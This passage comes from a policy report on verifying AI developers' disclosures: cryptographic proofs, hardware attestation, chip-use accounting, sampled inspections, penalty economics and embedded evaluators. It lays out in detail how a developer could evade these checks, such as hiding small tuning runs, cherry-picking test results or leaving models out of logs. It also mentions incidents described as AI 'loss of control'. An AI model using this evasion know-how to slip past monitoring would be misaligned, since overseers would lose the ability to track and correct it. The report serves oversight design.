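A developer could also run the same test ten times with different random choices and publish the best result with a valid proof. Sable prevents this if the auditor supplies the number that determines the model's random choices, because every repeat then gives the same answer. FlashProve doesn't check those choices. A developer could also cut a reply short, and FlashProve would accept it as complete.

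None of these systems covers a test that the developer never mentions. They secure correctness only.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, of exactly what it ran. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used this to test a model the auditor couldn't see with questions the developer couldn't see. The developer and the auditor each sent encrypted files to the sealed area. The chip ran the test and signed an attestation containing the score and the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the test program. The attestation then went into a public log.

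The same method can show that a product uses the model that was tested. A customer whose question is processed in another sealed area can receive a signed statement that the tested model wrote the answer. No company that Abraham and Bucknall examined gives its customers that kind of evidence.

The prototype ran a small, compressed model of 8 billion parameters at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the cost on an ordinary GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the extra cost of the sealed area. Most of the expense came from using CPUs instead of GPUs.

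Newer GPUs have largely removed that problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead on Nvidia's GPUs at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Models too large for one GPU were another obstacle, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that extends across several linked GPUs.

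Hardware attestation takes much less computation than mathematical proof, but it requires more trust. Song points out that an attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip maker's secret keys and software, and that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The developer may also have the machine in its own building, where it can try to tamper with it. For an audit between parties that broadly trust the chip maker, hardware is probably the better choice today. Like a proof, an attestation ensures correctness for the tests it covers, but it would help with completeness only if developers had to run every safety test in a sealed area that logged each attempt.

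### Checking the register against the chips

Nuclear inspectors checked South Africa's list against the uranium that went into its plant. AI inspectors could similarly check a register of training runs against a developer's chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early detailed design:

1. **Chip records.** Governments track each chip from the factory, so that inspectors know how many a developer owns.
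2. **Sampled logs.** Software built into each chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory about once every ten days. It does so at random times, because the developer could otherwise swap in harmless weights just before each save.
3. **Training transcripts.** The developer keeps a record of the data, settings and intermediate versions behind every training run. For each fingerprint, it must produce a transcript that would have led to those weights.
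4. **Inspections.** Inspectors examine randomly chosen chips for missing logs and signs of tampering.

Inspectors would need to examine only a small share of a developer's chips to find a very large run. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 4,030 of them for a year. One randomly chosen chip has a 4% chance of having been used in the run, but a random sample of 56 has about a 90% chance of including at least one that was. Shavit estimates that 60 inspections a year would be needed, allowing for chips that happened not to save a fingerprint.

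| Operations beyond the permitted limit | Chips needed to do them in a year | Inspections a year for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1×10^23 | 10 | 24,300 |
| 2.6×10^24 | 82 | 2,980 |
| 9.9×10^24 | 314 | 771 |
| 1.3×10^26 | 4,030 | 60 |

Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems. Checking a transcript by repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, and the repeat might not give exactly the same weights. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the design needs.

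Inspectors could instead compare total chip time with the work that the developer declares. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula for cloud companies:

operations = peak speed per chip × utilisation × running time × number of chips

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, performs about 3.1×10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% of peak speed. If the developer declares training, experiments and customer use totalling 2.8×10^26, then 3×10^25 operations are missing. They might have gone into an unlisted model, but if the chips ran at 36% of peak speed, nothing is missing. In this example, a hidden run of 10^26 operations would be hard to attribute to measurement error, while one of 3×10^25 could go unnoticed.

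A developer may also have an innocent reason for declaring fewer operations than its chips performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5×10^25. A dishonest developer could claim that such repetition accounts for the computation used in a hidden run.

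In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues look for ways to narrow these gaps. Power meters could show how hard the chips worked, and devices on the cables between chips could record the data they exchange. A small computer that both sides trust could then repeat parts of the declared work to check whether the records match. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips issue a signed receipt for each job. The receipts and any idle time would then have to add up to the data centre's full capacity.

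Researchers have shown with FlashProve and the sealed test area that a developer can tie a result to a model. They have demonstrated much less of what is needed to account for all the work in a data centre. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the devices for checking data centres didn't exist or hadn't faced serious attempts to defeat them. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, an apparently more recent design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a working draft that includes a request for experts to find its mistakes. No published trial seems to have accounted for all the work in a large data centre.

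### What chip records would miss

More efficient training weakens this method every year. If engineers learn to train an equally capable model with a third of the operations, inspectors need to examine roughly three times as many chips to find it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were already trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Kaplan.

When a developer rents chips, its reported use can be checked against the cloud company's billing records, which the developer can't edit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total chip use to the US government or an accredited auditor twice a year. But a developer could divide a run among several cloud companies or rent through subsidiaries, so someone would have to combine the reports. There is no such outside record for a company like Google,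 which trains on chips in its own data centres.

Small tuning runs leave a more serious gap. Tuning an existing model for hacking might take 10^22 operations, or about 116 chip-days at full speed. In the 90-day example, that is roughly 0.001% of the available chip time. No meter would detect it, even though the resulting model could be the most dangerous one the company has.

Safety tests use even less computation. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters attempts 100 hacking tasks and processes a million tokens on each. At two operations per parameter per token, the test needs about 2×10^19 operations, or less than six hours on one chip. A developer could run it every night without a noticeable change in the accounts, so chip records can't show that a bad test result is missing.

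Chip accounting can therefore check completeness for large training runs but little else. It is still the only method here that could show that a register is incomplete. A developer with twelve models could register four, commit to their fingerprints and correctly prove every test result. The only evidence that it had trained any others would be the chip maker's sales records, electricity meter readings and the cloud company's bills.

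## Inspection, auditors and penalties

Sales records, meter readings and cloud bills can reveal that a developer left out a model only if someone has the right to compare them with what the developer submitted. To be deterred, the developer must also expect to lose more by leaving the model out than it gains.

### The price of an omission

On average, an omission doesn't pay when

p × L > G,

where p is the probability that a regulator catches and punishes the developer, L is what the developer then loses, and G is what it gains by leaving the item out. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation. If one omission in ten ends in that fine, the average cost is $100,000, so the fine deters only omissions worth less than that.

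Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion and earns $400 million in profit from government contracts. It is about to launch a product that should bring in another $5 million in profit a day.

| What the developer loses if punished | Loss | Gains deterred if p is 10% | Gains deterred if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine in California | $1 million | Below $100,000 | Below $500,000 |
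| Maximum fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | Below $300,000 | Below $1.5 million |
| 30 days of sales of the new product | $150 million | Below $15 million | Below $75 million |
| Its government contracts | $400 million | Below $40 million | Below $200 million |
| Maximum EU fine, at 3% of turnover | $600 million | Below $60 million | Below $300 million |

If a bad test result would delay the launch by 30 days, hiding it is worth $150 million to the developer. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter that even if detection were certain, but the EU fine would if the chance of detection were above 25%. Delaying the product by the same 30 days as a penalty wouldn't deter it either, because a developer that got caught would be no worse off than if it had been honest, and it might not get caught.

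The probability p is the chance that a regulator both detects an omission and punishes the developer for it. A regulator that finds half of all omissions but fines only a fifth of the developers it catches has a p of 10%. The FDA could fine sponsors for missing trial results, but by April 2026 it had never collected such a fine.

A developer can also face lawsuits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The break-in hadn't triggered California's incident-reporting requirement. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes this to the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records,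 so it may also reveal older omissions.

The formula treats a company as a single person, but the employee who prepares a submission may pay none of the fine. Requiring a named executive to sign a statement that the inventory is complete could deter omissions more cheaply than a larger fine, because the executive would be personally responsible for a false statement.

### Checking a sample of the log

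Suppose a regulator has a log of a developer's 50 training runs. Some entries have no matching report, often for good reasons. To check an entry, an inspector has to find out what the run produced and whether the developer should have reported it. This could take days, so the inspector checks only a random sample.

If the developer wrongly left out 5 of the 50 runs, the chance that a sample of ten misses all five is

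(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.31.

The inspector therefore has about a 69% chance of finding at least one.

| Runs wrongly left out, of 50 | Chance of finding one in 5 checks | In 10 checks | In 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 42% | 69% | 93% |

A developer that hides one very dangerous model is much harder to catch than a developer that carelessly omits five harmless models. The inspector could check the five runs that used the most computing power and five others chosen at random. This would catch any hidden run among the largest five, but it would reduce the chance of catching a single smaller hidden run from 20% to 11%. Smaller runs still matter because tuning a model for hacking takes little computing power.

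If an inspector finds an unreported run, they should check all the developer's other runs too. Otherwise the developer is penalized for one omission and keeps the gains from any others.

All of this assumes that the log is complete. If the developer never logged the five runs, the inspector could check all 45 entries and find nothing wrong.

### Announcing how much inspectors will check

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study whether an auditor should announce how intensively it will inspect companies' deletion of personal data. People can ask a company to delete their data, but a model trained on the data still carries traces of it. Removing those traces makes the model less accurate, so the company is tempted to do it badly. The auditor chooses how many tests to run, each of which costs money and may miss a violation. If any test detects one,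 the auditor fines the company and orders it to remove the data properly.

In one version of the game, the company and the auditor choose at the same time, and in the other, the auditor first commits publicly to a number of tests. Lin and colleagues proved that the auditor gets better value for money when it commits first. An auditor that hasn't committed is tempted to save money by testing less whenever it expects the company to comply, and a company that anticipates this will comply less.

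In simulations with real data, announcing the number raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% over an earlier method and the company's by up to 75%. The first figure is probably so large because the auditor's payoff was very low to begin with, and neither figure is a forecast for AI submissions.

The argument for commitment should also apply to a regulator with a reliable log. The regulator could announce that it will check ten runs in every 50, without revealing which ones, so that developers can estimate the expected penalty for an omission. But the argument assumes that every test has some chance of detecting the violation. If a model is missing from the log, no number of tests on the other models will reveal the omission.

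Lin and colleagues also found that the auditor may need fewer tests as deletion requests increase, because the company then removes data less thoroughly and its violations become easier to detect. This might apply to a developer that leaves out many runs, as in the sampling table, but not to one that hides a single model.

### How much auditors can see

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs. Their cost estimates are very rough.

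| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system and a few internal documents about it | Undisclosed models and training runs; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems, samples of logs, records of chip use, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; problems outside the sample |
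| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models from the inside, with detailed accounts of chip use | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Auditors at either level would not reliably find an undisclosed model. An AAL-2 auditor can detect some cherry-picked test results because it reruns a sample of the developer's internal tests. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

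They also recommend that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. A refusal would then count against the company even if ordinary readers aren't suspicious enough. But auditors can apply this rule only to things they know to ask for.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different scale, with three access levels (AL1 to AL3) that describe how deeply an evaluator can examine a single model. At AL1, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, and they receive minimal information about it. At AL2, they also get limited access to the model's internal calculations and receive substantial information. At AL3, they have full access to the model's internals, can train it further, and receive comprehensive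 information.

More time also lets evaluators design tests for the particular model and repeat any that go wrong. Reviews before release range from less than a week to more than 20 business days. The UK institute and the non-profit Apollo Research had less than a week to review Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even when an evaluator has AL3 access and a month to work, the developer chooses which model to provide.

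Goyal and colleagues asked how far auditors can make up for limited access by asking more questions ("data") or using more computing power. For each of three audit tasks, they trained small neural networks to act as the auditor and varied the access, data and computing power. They then looked for combinations that performed equally well to see how much of one resource can replace another.

More questions and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a simple model treats two groups differently. Access was decisive, however, for detecting a developer that answers the auditor's question with the model's response to a different input. Some access to the models' internal calculations was crucial for detecting lies by four large language models, but deeper access added little.

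These results could help a developer and an auditor negotiate, for example by trading some access for more questions, but no number of questions can replace an inventory.

Reviewers may also accept a developer's summary of its evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

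### Evaluators inside the company

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Evaluators who work inside a company and can look around and talk to staff are much more likely to come across a model the company never mentioned to outsiders.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the broadest arrangement so far. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture. It can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Risk assessors presumably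 know which models exist, so METR may be able to identify nearly all of them, though the published terms don't promise a complete list.

OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for security or commercial reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the four assessors OpenAI chose will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

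*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce, another non-profit, gets six weeks with "a handful" of models, at least one of them used only in-house. Transluce can't publish its results on in-house models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce will publish what further access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know about some of the gaps in its access.

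An investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why evaluators need to be able to come back with more questions. According to Goyal and colleagues, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research sent three researchers, who had seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that the researchers first planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. It isn't clear that OpenAI left the transcripts out deliberately, but the researchers would have missed them on a single visit.

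Staff can report an omission safely only if they can speak to evaluators privately. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) asked for direct one-on-one conversations with relevant employees. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only to approved employees. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer without that approval who wanted to mention an unreported model would therefore have to do so with the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also criticised the lack of access to Slack, where employees talk to one another.

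OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Employees may be reluctant to speak anyway. In October OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, the dismissals probably made its employees more cautious about talking to outsiders.

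### The same omission under four regimes

The made-up developer with twelve models does not want to disclose its in-house research model, which solved 63 of 100 hacking tasks. The chance that the omission is discovered, and the penalty if it is, depend on the regime.

| Regime | Would the tester learn of the model? | Who chooses and pays the tester? | Can staff report the omission safely? | What does the developer risk? |
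|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Only through a leak or a tip | The government pays; the developer chooses what to submit | Depends on general whistleblower law | Bad publicity |
| Testing tied to government contracts | Only if the contract requires a full list | The government | Yes, if fraud law covers the false list | Its contracts, plus damages for a false list |
| Mandatory audit | Only if the auditor can demand complete records | Usually the developer | Depends on the audit law | A fine and a critical report |
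| Standing access inside the company | Probably, if access is broad | The developer chooses; payment varies | Only if they can talk privately | Bad publicity, and evaluators it can expel |

CNA reported in May 2026 that Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the US government to test frontier models before public release and deny contracts to companies that fail. The proposal as described wouldn't cover a research model that its developer doesn't plan to release. The government could fix that by making contractors certify a full list of their powerful models, including those used in-house.

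Certification would also give employees a reason to come forward. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss. An employee who brings a successful case can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. This would deter only companies that want government business, and a court would have to agree that the omitted model mattered to the contract.

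A mandatory audit applies even if the developer wants nothing from the government. From 2028, auditors in Illinois could ask for training logs, but they might not look for a model below the law's threshold.

Standing access offers the best chance of finding the research model but the weakest penalty for hiding it. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. A law that gave AI evaluators similar rights would combine the detection of standing access with the penalties of a mandatory audit, and it seems the most promising of these arrangements for in-house models.

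### Objections to compulsory completeness

Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals, and that both sought significant control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports. In March 2025, Google asked the US government to avoid "overbroad disclosure requirements", according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*.

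Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage the risk with measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and limits on what each evaluator can open. A basic register entry also reveals much less than a full evaluation, but it could still help a competitor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information as commercially sensitive, so the regulator would have to keep the register confidential.

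Small firms couldn't afford a full audit. A $300,000 audit would take 6% of annual revenue at a company earning $5 million, while even a $1 million audit would take only 0.2% at a company earning $500 million. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would therefore apply only to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. A small company could still tune a dangerous model without meeting either threshold. A cheap registration requirement could cover such companies without a full audit.

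A duty to hand over every result could discourage developers from testing, as the economic theory predicts. A regulator could counter this by requiring certain tests, treating untested models as dangerous, and letting auditors run their own tests.

**Evaluators who depend on a company for money or future access may go easy on it.** Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator. The two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI but needs its permission to come back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

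METR and Redwood stood by their findings on Hugging Face, but said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that many evaluators are tied to the AI industry through their funders and former employers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, for missing recent employment and pending job offers. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that some US officials were wary of many evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

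The best remedy is probably to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Some factories kept hiring their own pollution auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment alone achieved. AI also has far fewer qualified auditors to assign, and many of them have worked for the companies they would examine.

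**Governments could abuse the information or compete for it.** When President Trump signed the June order on model testing, the White House said that overseeing every new model would be "government overreach" and would harm free speech and innovation. Republic World's *Trump Signs AI Security Order Targeting Frontier Labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google* also quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He worried that the government could "weaponize" the process against companies it is clashing with, such as Anthropic, because the NSA director has discretion over which models qualify.

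Registering a model is much less intrusive than testing it, and a regulator with a complete list of models could still choose to test only a few. A fixed rule for which models go on the list would also leave officials less discretion than the June order does. Anthropic told the government in March 2025 that developers like itself should have to test their systems if evidence emerged of critical national security risks.

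Compulsory lists could worsen the competition between governments that may have kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. If the United States and the UK both demanded a complete list, the American government might forbid developers to give theirs to the British. Allied governments could agree to share basic entries from the lists immediately while letting one country test a new model first, so that the UK institute would at least know which models it was waiting for.
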